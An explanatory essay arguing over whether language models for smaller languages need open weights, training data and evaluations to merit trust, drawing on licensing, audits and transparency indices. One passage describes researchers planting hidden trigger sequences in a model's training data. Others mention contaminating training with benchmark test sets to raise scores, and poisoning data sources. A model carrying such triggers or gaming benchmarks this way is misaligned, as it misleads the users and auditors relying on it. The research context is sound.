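# Openness and public training data as conditions for trustworthy language models in smaller languages

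## What can be opened in a language model, and why smaller languages are a special case

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of existing text, and most of what developers can gather is in English. Speakers of Danish, Basque or Northern Sámi therefore often use models that companies elsewhere built mainly for other people, from text those companies rarely disclose. Researchers and public bodies in several countries have responded with models and text collections of their own. Many of them hold that a model for a smaller language deserves trust only if outsiders can inspect its internal numbers, the text it learned from and the tests behind its scores. "Smaller" here means having little digital text and commercial attention compared with English, so the word covers Dutch and Danish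 as well as Romansh and Sámi.

A developer can make some of these things public and keep others private. Knowing how a model is built makes it easier to see which ones matter.

### From web pages to a working model

The work starts with collecting text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes how a European academic consortium took 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, two organisations that store copies of the web. Hardly any of that text is usable as it stands, so the consortium's software strips out page code and menus, predicts the language of each page, removes near-duplicates and gives each document a quality score. About 30 trillion tokens (the units in which a model reads text, usually words or parts of words) remained, in close to 200 languages. Filtering involves many judgement calls, such as how the software should tell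 Danish from Norwegian, or how bad a document has to be before it is removed. These first steps produce a list of sources, the filtering code and the training corpus. The consortium published its corpus and code.

Pretraining is the next stage, and the longest and most expensive. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete worked example from the chipmaker AMD. AMD pretrained a small model, with three billion weights, on 4.07 trillion tokens of general text and then on another 58 billion tokens with an emphasis on mathematics and reasoning. Besides the final weights, a run like this leaves training code, settings, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

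A pretrained model continues text but is poor at following instructions, so developers tune it. Liu and colleagues tuned their model first on 2.3 million pairs of instructions and good responses, then on comparisons showing which of two answers people would prefer. Tuning produces new weights and adds at least two datasets to the training data, which are easy to forget when someone calls a model's training data open.

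Evaluation comes last, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. In *Family Matters*, Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025) built one for Faroese from pairs of sentences, one correct and one corrupted, for instance by swapping two words. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence. A developer can publish the test items, the exact prompts, the scoring code and the model's answers, or only the final score.

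Teams working on smaller languages often take another developer's pretrained model and continue its pretraining on text in their own language. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but the original training data still influences the resulting model, and the team may have no way of finding out what that data was.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, keep their data there and tune the model further. They normally do not get the training corpus or the code that produced the weights. A fully open model comes with weights, training code and either the training text or the means to rebuild it.

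The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats "open source", a common name for the middle group, as a misnomer for most of the models in it. Its example is Meta's Llama family, which has a restrictive licence and comes with code for running the models but not for training them. The report describes a spectrum of openness on which some models are hard to place. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research project, came with weights, data and code, but its licence restricts how people may use it.

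Open weights give a public body much more secure access to a model than a closed model does. A company can alter or withdraw a closed model at will, whereas open weights cannot be "retroactively closed", as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it, so a ministry that has downloaded a model keeps it. But the ministry can learn little from the weights about the data the model was trained on.

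### The dispute over the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source AI Definition is the most prominent attempt to specify how much a developer must release. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued version 1.0 in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters (weights), the complete code for processing the data and training the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This description, which the definition calls "data information", must cover where all the data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and where others can get any data that is available, if necessary for a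 fee.

So the definition requires developers to describe their training data thoroughly, but not to release all of it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that is legally free to share. They must list public web data and purchasable data, and say where to get it. They need only describe in detail the data that nobody may share, such as medical records. Among the models that volunteers checked against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

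Critics objected to the definition at once. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) complained that it does not require that the public be able to reproduce the system, because its requirements for licensing and disclosing training sets are too weak. He said the Initiative had ruled out a stricter text because no existing system could have met it. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), parts of the community behind Debian, a free operating system, hold that most models meeting the definition could not be included in Debian because nobody may redistribute their training data as "source". The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework instead grades releases in three classes and reserves the top one for developers who publish raw training datasets, checkpoints and logs. A year after the definition appeared, FOSS Force (2025) still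 listed the missing requirement for open training data first among the complaints.

The Initiative's defence is mostly legal. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the text was in draft, gives the example of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. The Pile was taken offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, but sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. If openness required the dataset itself, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source on the day of the takedown. The FAQ also makes two points that apply especially to smaller languages: a strict rule would limit open-source AI to the "tiny" niche of what developers can train on open data alone, and much Indigenous knowledge has protections that do not fit with free resharing.

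It also argues that practitioners don't normally use training data when they change a model. That seems right about modification, since a team can tune a Danish chatbot without the original corpus. The argument is less persuasive about the freedom to study. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned its Danish from newspapers or from machine-translated advertising needs the text, or at least a way to get it, because the quality of a description depends on the developer's honesty and diligence. A model trained partly on confidential records could satisfy the definition even if no outsider could rebuild its corpus, but it would not be fully open. Even Kühn, who regards freely licensed and public training sets as the ideal, wrote that he did not yet know whether they were the only acceptable arrangement. The matter is still unsettled, and in the autumn of 2026 the Open Source Initiative's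 *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) began collecting views on the definition's future.

### Three tiers of open data

"Open data", like "open model", can mean different things. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tiers of open data, each of which includes the one before.

A dataset is *replicable* if its developer has disclosed the sources and processing steps in enough detail for an independent party to produce a substantially similar one. For example, Google's web corpus C4 originally consisted of instructions and code for constructing the dataset, without the text. An *open access* dataset can also be downloaded, but with no guarantee that its contents can be legally reused. Anyone may use, change and share an *openly licensed* dataset, including every document in it, for any purpose.

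Danish has good examples of the upper two tiers. In *Dynaword*, Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) list the Danish part of FineWeb, a filtered web collection of about 26 billion tokens, as open access, and their own Danish Dynaword, at 4.8 billion tokens, as openly licensed. They list no Danish corpus that is only replicable. The nearest case is the Danish portion of mC4, the multilingual version of C4, which Baack and colleagues put in the lowest tier. On these figures, a developer who uses only openly licensed text gives up more than four fifths of the downloadable Danish text.

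The top two tiers are easy to confuse because a collection and its contents can have different licences. Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, has a permissive licence, but it covers only the compilation. The people who wrote the individual web pages never agreed to it, and a compiler cannot agree on their behalf. Baack and colleagues report that many people nonetheless take Dolma to be openly licensed because of the compilation's licence.

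### Licences, mining and opt-outs

Copyright normally reserves copying to the rights holder. The Creative Commons licences are standard texts that rights holders use to give permission in advance, subject to conditions. *Attribution* requires users to credit the author. *Share-alike* requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to put it under the same licence. *Non-commercial* rules out commercial use, and *no derivatives* rules out distributing altered versions. A text with only the first two conditions still counts as openly licensed. Either of the other two disqualifies it, because an open licence must let people use and change the text for any purpose, including commercial ones.

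The Faroese benchmarks of Kunz and colleagues show how licence conditions can pass from existing datasets to new ones. The team released its grammar test under an attribution and share-alike licence. Its comprehension test also has a non-commercial condition, in keeping with the datasets it drew on. Both are free to download, but only the first is open in the strict sense. It can also be hard to find out what a licence covers. Baack and colleagues point out that software can easily detect a Creative Commons notice on a web page but cannot tell whether the notice covers the article or only a photograph in it.

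Developers in the European Union do not always need a licence to train models on copyrighted works. The 2019 Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text in bulk. One allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research. The other allows anyone, including companies, to copy such works unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable form. The EU has since added requirements to disclose some information about training content.

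These exceptions permit copying for analysis, but an article on All Things Open, an open-source community site, notes that they do not permit redistributing the copyrighted text. A developer can therefore lawfully train on a newspaper archive but be forbidden to publish the corpus. Opt-outs also limit openness. Baack and colleagues observe that if authors can withdraw their work at any time, nobody can keep working with a verifiably identical dataset, and a later attempt to rebuild the corpus will produce a different one.

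For English these are serious constraints on an abundant supply. A smaller language has less to spare.

### How little text there is

The table gives the amount of text that several projects found or collected.

| Language | Amount of text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion tokens | Oepen and colleagues |
| Finnish | 73 billion tokens | Oepen and colleagues |
| Norwegian | 52 billion tokens | Oepen and colleagues |
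| Basque | 3.2 billion tokens | Oepen and colleagues |
| Faroese | 95 million words or tokens | Kunz and colleagues |

The Faroese figure comes from a different collection, FineWeb-2, and Kunz and colleagues give it in words in one place and tokens in another, so it is reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The gaps between languages are large enough to be clear despite this imprecision. There are 5,000 English tokens for every Basque one, and AMD's small model was trained, in its first stage alone, on about 55 times as much text as the entire Finnish collection contains.

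For still smaller languages, the available text is far smaller than a typical training corpus. *LLiMba* (2026), a project to adapt an existing model to Sardinian, started with about 13.5 million tokens. Removing duplicates and text in other languages left about 11.5 million. *Two CFG Nahuatl for automatic corpora expansion* (2025) works with 6.63 million tokens of Nahuatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico and El Salvador, and describes this as too little to train a modern language model. Northern Sámi has a smaller corpus than Faroese. Large multilingual datasets may include a language but offer little variety of text. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but for many of the smallest, the text is almost entirely the Bible or Wikipedia.

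A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to what public training data it has. Somali has roughly 25 million speakers, several times as many as Danish, but *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) found no stand-alone Somali pretraining corpus on any public registry before its release. Somali text was available only as part of collections covering a hundred or more languages, with no documentation of its own.

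"Smaller languages" therefore covers two different situations. National languages such as Danish, Finnish and Norwegian have billions of tokens of text, along with publishers, libraries and ministries, but much of the best text belongs to somebody. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a Norwegian corpus that grew from 25 billion to 88.45 billion tokens partly through news articles and broadcast transcripts from industry partners. Sámi made up 0.155% of its Norwegian portion. For languages with a few million tokens, training a separate model from scratch is hardly an option. Their speakers depend on a base model that others built for other languages, so those developers make most of the decisions about openness. The speakers themselves could open only their own text, and publishing it might mean handing over most of what the community has ever put online.

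The claim to be tested is that openness is necessary, so that a model for a smaller language does not merit trust unless its weights, training text and evaluation are open, however well it performs. One closed or open-weight model that outsiders could check adequately by other means would refute this claim. It is stronger than the claim that openness helps, which few would dispute, since more people can find faults when the weights, text and tests are public, and some of them will. It does not imply that openness is enough, and the Open Source Initiative itself states that its definition does not enforce trustworthy development.

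## The arguments that trust requires openness

### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude people have towards someone, and trustworthiness as a property the other party has or lacks. For example, people may like an unreliable chatbot or dislike a reliable one. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate focuses on the attitude, which pollsters can easily measure, when people need to know who deserves their trust. By her reasoning, a survey showing that Danes prefer open models would be evidence of their attitudes, not of whether the models are trustworthy.

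The encyclopedia also separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, where the other party really is trustworthy. If a closed model were excellent at Danish and honestly built, trust in it would be well-grounded, even if nobody outside the company had good evidence for it. So the claim that trust requires openness is best read as a claim about evidence, since secrecy takes away other people's grounds for relying on a model without making the model worse.

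Trust is usually limited to particular tasks. A model that deserves trust for summarising council minutes may not deserve it for legal advice. Trust also differs from reliance, since a person can rely on an alarm clock but cannot be betrayed by it. "Trust in a model" is mostly reliance on software, combined with trust in the people who can answer for it, namely those who built it and those who decided to use it.

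### The accountability argument

The argument for openness starts from the premise that someone must be accountable for the model. Other people must be able to check that party's claims about it, which requires evidence that the developer does not control.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a company or ministry, and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a long technical report does not meet this definition if no forum is entitled to question the developer. A public chatbot involves at least two actors, the developer and the public body that bought the model, and the public body cannot explain what the developer never told it.

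Developers' claims need checking because, as O'Neill observes, untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. An honest developer and a dishonest one will therefore describe themselves in much the same way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that AI companies rarely publish the exact conditions of an evaluation or disclose whether they softened or withheld bad results. A developer who chooses the test, runs it and reports the score controls the evidence at every stage.

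Advocates of openness conclude that the weights, the training text and the evaluation must be public, which assumes that publication is the only dependable way to put the evidence in other hands. An auditor given access under a duty of confidentiality would also have evidence outside the developer's control. Most of the serious disagreement is about this assumption. Baack and colleagues offer some support for it when they argue that open datasets let auditors and researchers take up new lines of inquiry, including ones that involve altering the training data. An auditor under contract has less freedom to do this, because the contract mostly determines what the auditor looks for.

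Even with the extra premise, the argument shows openness to be necessary but not sufficient. Bovens calls open government an important prerequisite for accountability, but points out that information can be public without any forum scrutinising it. O'Neill adds that evidence has to be usable by people who are not experts, unlike consent forms that patients sign without understanding them. A resident of Odense can't use billions of tokens of Danish until someone competent searches them and tells her what they contain, and she then has to trust that person. O'Neill accepts this regress in a lecture on the University of Cambridge's website, where she says that all guarantees are incomplete and that at some point people just have to trust.

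### What each artefact lets an outsider check

Published weights give outsiders a fixed object to test. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe the problems that arise without one. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the comparison. A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters and web search to its model, and an outsider cannot tell which of them produced a given answer.

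Closed services also tend to return only text, which rules out some of the best tests of grammar. The Faroese grammar benchmark, for example, requires the probability that the model assigns to each sentence. A tester can instead ask a closed model which of two sentences is correct, but Michaelov and colleagues note that this is a different task that favours larger and more heavily tuned models. Losing one benchmark matters for a language that has very few.

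Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends plain querying as the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself, is easy for auditors to repeat, and still works when the developer changes the model's design. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue in effect that this minimum is too low. With the weights, an auditor can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and tune it. With the data, code and documentation, the auditor can also examine how the developer built the model and target the tests better. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum for every audit need not be enough for a rigorous one.

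A model's weights reveal little about how it was trained. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained *GAPERON*, a fully open family of French and English models, on text in which they had planted harmless material, including sequences that trigger a switch of language. Someone who had only the weights and did not know the trigger would be unlikely to discover this behaviour by chance.

With access to the training corpus, researchers can check its provenance (whose text it is, and on what terms), its bias (which newspapers, regions and decades dominate) and its contamination (whether it includes benchmark test items). Godey and colleagues continued training some of their models on a mixture that included benchmark test sets. These models had lagged behind their rivals but now reached competitive scores, while the quality of their writing fell moderately. Readers could not have detected this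 from the published scores alone. The team also searched the public training corpus of OLMo 2, another fully open model, for leaked test items. They found that the filters developers use to select high-quality web text tend to rate leaked test items very highly, so a developer could contaminate a corpus by trying to clean it.

Evaluation code and outputs are the easiest things to release, and they let outsiders check the reported scores. Michaelov and colleagues describe automatic scoring methods as brittle and noisy, and models as extremely sensitive to small changes in a prompt. If the developer publishes the prompts and the model's answers, any Danish speaker can find correct answers that the software marked wrong because of an unexpected spelling, even without the weights or the corpus.

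### Three levels of reproducibility

Outsiders can try to reproduce three things, and the difficulty rises steeply from one to the next.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can run it again on the same items with the same prompts and check whether they get substantially the same scores. They may not, because differences in hardware, software versions and numerical precision can change results. Michaelov and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report these details.

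They can repeat the data pipeline if the dataset is replicable in the sense explained earlier. Baack and colleagues want developers to publish the code and their reasons for each step. A successful repetition shows that the described steps produce that kind of corpus.

Outsiders can also check an open model by repeating the training run to see whether they get substantially the same model, but few have the resources. *GAPERON* took 15 months and three computing grants of more than a million processor hours. A deeper problem, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026), is that even with fully open models such as OLMo, Apertus and Pythia, there is no guarantee that the published recipe is exactly what produced the published weights. Processors round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time, and these tiny differences build up over a long run. An outsider who retrains the model and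 gets slightly different weights cannot be sure whether the cause is rounding or an undisclosed batch of data. *OPEN-1B* proposes using reproducible operators, which are basic calculations that give identical results on every run.

The accountability argument faces a difficulty because, unless someone can verify the training run, a published corpus is only the developer's claim about what the model learned from. Deception is unlikely in practice when a developer releases the corpus, the code and hundreds of checkpoints, since critics might find a lie by examining them. But requiring evidence wholly outside the developer's control would disqualify nearly every fully open model too. Advocates of openness must therefore accept a weaker standard, such as evidence that would be hard to fake, and consider whether other arrangements can also meet it.

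### Whether smaller languages strengthen the argument

The arguments so far also apply to English. Advocates can point to several features of smaller languages that seem to strengthen the case for openness, some much more than others.

Smaller languages have few outside testers. Someone soon notices and writes about a fault in a chatbot's English, but a fault in its Faroese may go unreported. Governments don't fill the gap. Vij et al. (2026) report a joint exercise in which participants from the EU and eight countries tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. These included Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, but the only official EU languages were English and French. Openness helps the few testers there are by letting them work on the same unchanged model and build on each other's results, but it does not create more testers. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) argues that nobody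 can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and a small language community may have only a handful of people with the skills and time for that role. This shortage makes openness more valuable to those who use it, but also makes it more likely to go unused.

Weak commercial incentives are a better reason for outside checking than for full openness. A company would lose little revenue if every Faroese customer left, so it has little reason to find or correct errors in Faroese. This is less true of Danish or Dutch, because governments that use those languages buy software in bulk and can write requirements into contracts. Where the incentive is missing, speakers need to be able to test and repair the model themselves, which mainly requires access to its weights and a licence that permits changes.

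The strongest argument for openness concerns the training text. A smaller language usually makes up a tiny share of a multilingual corpus, and outsiders often don't know how tiny, so good behaviour in English is poor evidence of good behaviour in Danish. Testers can measure a model's Danish directly, and a developer could disclose the share without publishing any text, but the share alone wouldn't show where the Danish text came from or how good it is. If a language has only two or three benchmarks, a leak of one into the corpus also makes much of the evidence about every model trained on that corpus unreliable. Searching the corpus is the most direct way to find such a leak.

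### A wrong answer from a municipal assistant

Suppose a Danish municipality runs an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits. A woman asks whether she can still appeal a decision she received 25 days ago. The assistant tells her that the three-week deadline has passed, so she gives up. In this invented case, the deadline is four weeks in Denmark and three weeks in Norway. The table shows what the municipality, or someone acting for the resident, could find out afterwards.

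| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant give this answer? | Yes, if the municipality kept a log | Yes, if the municipality kept a log | Yes, if the municipality kept a log |
| How often does the same version make this error? | Only while the vendor keeps that version available | Yes | Yes |
| Did the error come from the model or the software around it? | Partly; the rest depends on the vendor | Yes, if the municipality controls that software | Yes, if the municipality controls that software |
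| What text about the deadline did the model learn from? | No | No | Yes, by searching the corpus |
| Did that text cause the error? | No | No | Sometimes, by retraining without it |

The resident's complaint depends mostly on the log. If the log shows the wrong answer, the municipality gave bad advice, and a court or ombudsman can deal with that without knowing anything about neural networks. Michaelov and colleagues similarly argue that, in research, a closed model is enough to prove that something can happen.

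The municipality also needs to know how many other residents got the same answer or could still get it. With a closed model, it can ask the question again in a hundred wordings, but the vendor may have changed the model since. With open weights, it can run the version that gave the answer, with and without the municipal web pages that the assistant looks up before answering. If the error appears only with those pages, one of them is probably out of date, but if it appears without them, it comes from the model. Staff can then tune the model, or instruct it to quote the statute, and repeat the hundred questions to check whether the change worked.

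Only the corpus can show what the model learned from. An investigator might find hundreds of Norwegian pages about appeals that the language filter had labelled as Danish. This would suggest that the corpus contains other Norwegian rules too, and the municipality would know where to look next. She might also find nothing useful. Even if she finds such pages, they are only a probable cause until someone retrains the model without them, which a municipality will hardly ever pay for. If the developer made the assistant by continuing the pretraining of another company's open-weight model on an open Danish corpus, she can search only the Danish part.

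### Openness without power

The investigator may find the Norwegian pages and publish her results without anything changing. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, and several apply here. Exposure has no effect on an organisation that can tolerate the embarrassment. Important information can get lost in a very large release, which is an obvious danger with a corpus of trillions of tokens. And people who can see every component of a system may still not understand its behaviour, as engineers with full access to their own models regularly find.

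These points refute the claim that openness is enough. They are weaker against the claim that it is necessary, because a regulator with real powers still needs something to inspect. But Ananny and Crawford also hold that looking inside a system is sometimes unnecessary, and the municipal log is a fair example. They propose examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software. In Bovens's terms, someone has to supply the forum and the consequences, because releasing files does not provide them.

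Widder, West and Whittaker object in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that even a very open model leaves computing power, development tools and the means of reaching users with a few large companies, which can profit from open releases and use the language of openness to fend off regulation. Smaller languages are exposed to this dependence because most of their models are built on someone else's base model. The reply is that, in the accountability argument, openness is meant to provide evidence, not to redistribute power. That is correct, but a right to repeat a training run is of little use to people who cannot get the processors, so concentrated computing power also limits who can check a model.

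### Confidential audit as a substitute

The most serious challenge comes from people who want more scrutiny but doubt that publication will provide it. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable models, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to a model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while company boards and in some cases regulators would see the full report.

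A review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows that an auditor with privileged access can reach unwelcome conclusions. In its February 2026 risk report, the AI company Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. On its summary page, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. This process is close to Bovens's definition, with an account, a forum, questions and a public judgement, and it did not require anyone to publish model weights.

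Brundage and colleagues acknowledge most of the proposal's limits. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Findings can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. Auditors whom the company pays have a reason to be lenient, so the proposal calls for disclosing financial ties and researching other ways to pay auditors. Outsiders who doubt an auditor's conclusion cannot repeat the work without the same access.

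Audits are harder to arrange for smaller languages. METR examined an argument about catastrophic risk, but an audit of the quality of a model's Danish would need Danish readers, Danish tests and someone to pay for both. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. Denmark or the Netherlands could probably insist on one that covered its language, but the Faroe Islands would have much less leverage. Audits do have an advantage over publication where copyright or confidentiality forbids a developer to release the corpus, because a trusted inspector is then the only outsider who could read it.

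### Misuse, and the closed model that works better

Open weights help attackers as well as testers. Casper and colleagues value access to weights because it lets auditors tune the model and mount stronger attacks on it, but anyone else who downloads the weights can do the same. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts it as a benefit that testers can imitate attackers realistically by using the same public tools. The permanence of released weights protects a ministry from losing its model, but it also prevents the developer from recalling a dangerous one.

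The risk of misuse from releasing weights depends on the model. A small Danish model adds little to what a fraudster can already do with a commercial chatbot that writes fluent Danish. The developer of a very capable model may have good reason to keep the weights private. The objection is weaker against publishing test items, outputs and a list of training sources, which a developer can do without releasing the weights. It also bears on whether openness is worth the risk, not on whether people have grounds for trust without it, so someone still needs to check a model that is too dangerous to release.

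The remaining objection, and the one a municipal manager is most likely to raise, is that the closed model gives better answers. Michaelov and colleagues reply that outsiders cannot make a reliable comparison, so no one should take such claims at face value or choose a closed model for research on reported performance alone. That is a good reply for a scientist, but the manager has a narrower question, which she can test by putting 500 real questions from residents to both models and having caseworkers mark the answers blind. A model must be competent to be trustworthy, and openness is no substitute for competence. If the closed model makes half as many errors, residents are better off with it, however easy the other is to inspect.

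Her test covers only one version of the assistant and the questions she thought to ask, so its results soon go out of date. This is tolerable where a caseworker checks every draft before it goes out, but much less so where the assistant answers residents directly and its mistakes can make them lose their appeals.

### The version that survives

The arguments support a need for openness only where a model advises the public directly and no independent body has both the access and the language skills to examine it. Outsiders then need a fixed version they can test, an evaluation they can repeat, and access to the training text for questions about provenance, bias and contamination. Many smaller languages are probably in this situation today. Openness is not necessary in every case, because the arguments' premises require independent evidence, which a competent auditor with full access could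 supply confidentially. For modest uses, a careful test and a human reader may be enough. A government that set up and paid for a body able to examine the model would weaken the case for publishing the corpus, though it would still have to persuade its citizens to trust the inspectors.

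## Audits of what developers disclose

Checking whether a developer has described its training corpus in writing takes much less skill, storage and time than searching the corpus, and several groups now check dozens of models at once. Their audits give the broadest picture of how much outsiders can learn about where models come from. But the evidence is indirect, because an auditor who finds a corpus size in a technical report gives the developer credit for disclosing it without counting the tokens.

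### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a group of researchers based mainly at Stanford University has scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Thirty cover the model and its evaluation, and 36 cover its use after release.

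Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. The team compiled reports on six more from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the decisions. Companies could then reply with corrections and further disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The results therefore partly measure how willing a company was to take part. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, mainly, the team believes, because they included information it could hardly have found itself.

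The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because the team kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Still, part of the fall reflects less disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs reported a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025.

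Companies were most secretive about training data. Five indicators cover the corpus's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could rebuild it. Companies met 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 met none. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta met only the indicator for size. IBM met all five and Writer met two, so only IBM and possibly Writer adequately described the languages in their data.

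Wan and colleagues see copyright lawsuits as one reason developers don't disclose their sources, since a published list can help a plaintiff. Google gave another reason, the risk that attackers will plant harmful text in sources they know it uses. IBM's full marks suggest that a company can overcome both obstacles, at least if its business customers want to know what they are buying.

Open weights are a poor guide to how much a developer discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but DeepSeek scored only 32 points and Alibaba 26. Mistral, the only company from the European Union, scored 18 for a closed model, with no points for disclosing what went into it. The Index also leaves out universities and non-profits, which build many of the models for smaller languages.

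### What happens from one release to the next

A company's score does not show how its documentation changes when it replaces one model with another. In *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), Islam and Zaman examined this by auditing 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is a single release or a group of variants that the developer documented together. They used the Stanford-based index's 24 indicators on pretraining, with the wording unchanged, and looked for evidence in technical reports, model cards, official repositories and published code.

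ChatGPT drafted the scores. One author then checked every decision against the documents, and the other checked them again. Wan and colleagues calculated how often two independent readers agreed, but these two authors could not, because the second could see the existing decisions.

All 27 open-weight entries scored lower for documentation than the 14 entries in the other group, which corresponds closely to fully open models. The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24 and ranged from 1 to 10, while the others averaged 16.07 and ranged from 14 to 18.

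Part of this gap arises because Islam and Zaman sorted models into the two groups largely by whether training code and data were available, and two of the 24 criteria give points for the same thing. Every fully open entry met both, and no open-weight entry met either. Without these two criteria, the gap would shrink from about 10.9 points to 8.9. Published code also makes it easier to earn other points, such as those for explaining how the developer filtered the text. The comparison describes the two kinds of release accurately, but it can't show that opening a model makes its developer keep better records.

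The comparisons within families avoid most of this problem. Ten families had more than one entry, which gave 24 pairs of successive releases.

| Family | Group | Scores out of 24, oldest entry first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Open-weight | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | Open-weight | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi | Open-weight | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
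| Mistral | Open-weight | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | Fully open | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 | Fully open | 17, 15 |
| Marin | Fully open | 16, 16 |

The newer release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. In total, newer releases lost 38 points and gained 28. A newer release got credit for older documentation only if the developer had stated that it still applied. A lost point therefore means that Islam and Zaman found no adequate statement covering the newer model, not that the developer withdrew anything. Some lost points may reflect unchanged practices that the developer did not describe again. Older models may also have had more time to accumulate documentation.

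OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the American non-profit Ai2, both scored 17, but six of the 24 decisions changed. OLMo 3 gained points for its disclosure of its web crawler and how sites can opt out of it, the mix of subject areas in its data, and the hardware used in training. It lost points for its disclosure of the total amount of computing, who provided that computing, and whether the model derives from earlier ones. The newer documentation is therefore more useful to someone interested in the corpus, but may be less useful to someone estimating what it would take to repeat the training.

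Llama's score has risen, but its reports no longer give details that matter more to some readers than those Meta has added. Meta's report on Llama 1 named seven sources and gave the share of each, including 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from Wikipedia. Its report on Llama 2 described the corpus only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, Meta again explained its filtering in detail, which raised the score from 6 to 8, but still did not name the sources or give their shares. It reported a mix of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, with Dutch, Danish and every other language in the last category combined in that 8%.

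### What the audits reveal about a single language

Developers disclose the size of a corpus far more readily than its contents, as a selection of Islam and Zaman's criteria shows.

| Criterion | Open-weight entries that met it (of 27) | Fully open entries that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets in the corpus | 1 | 8 |
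| Methods of filtering and processing | 10 | 14 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the corpus | 0 | 14 |
| Mix of subject areas | 0 | 3 |
| Mix of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0 | 0 |
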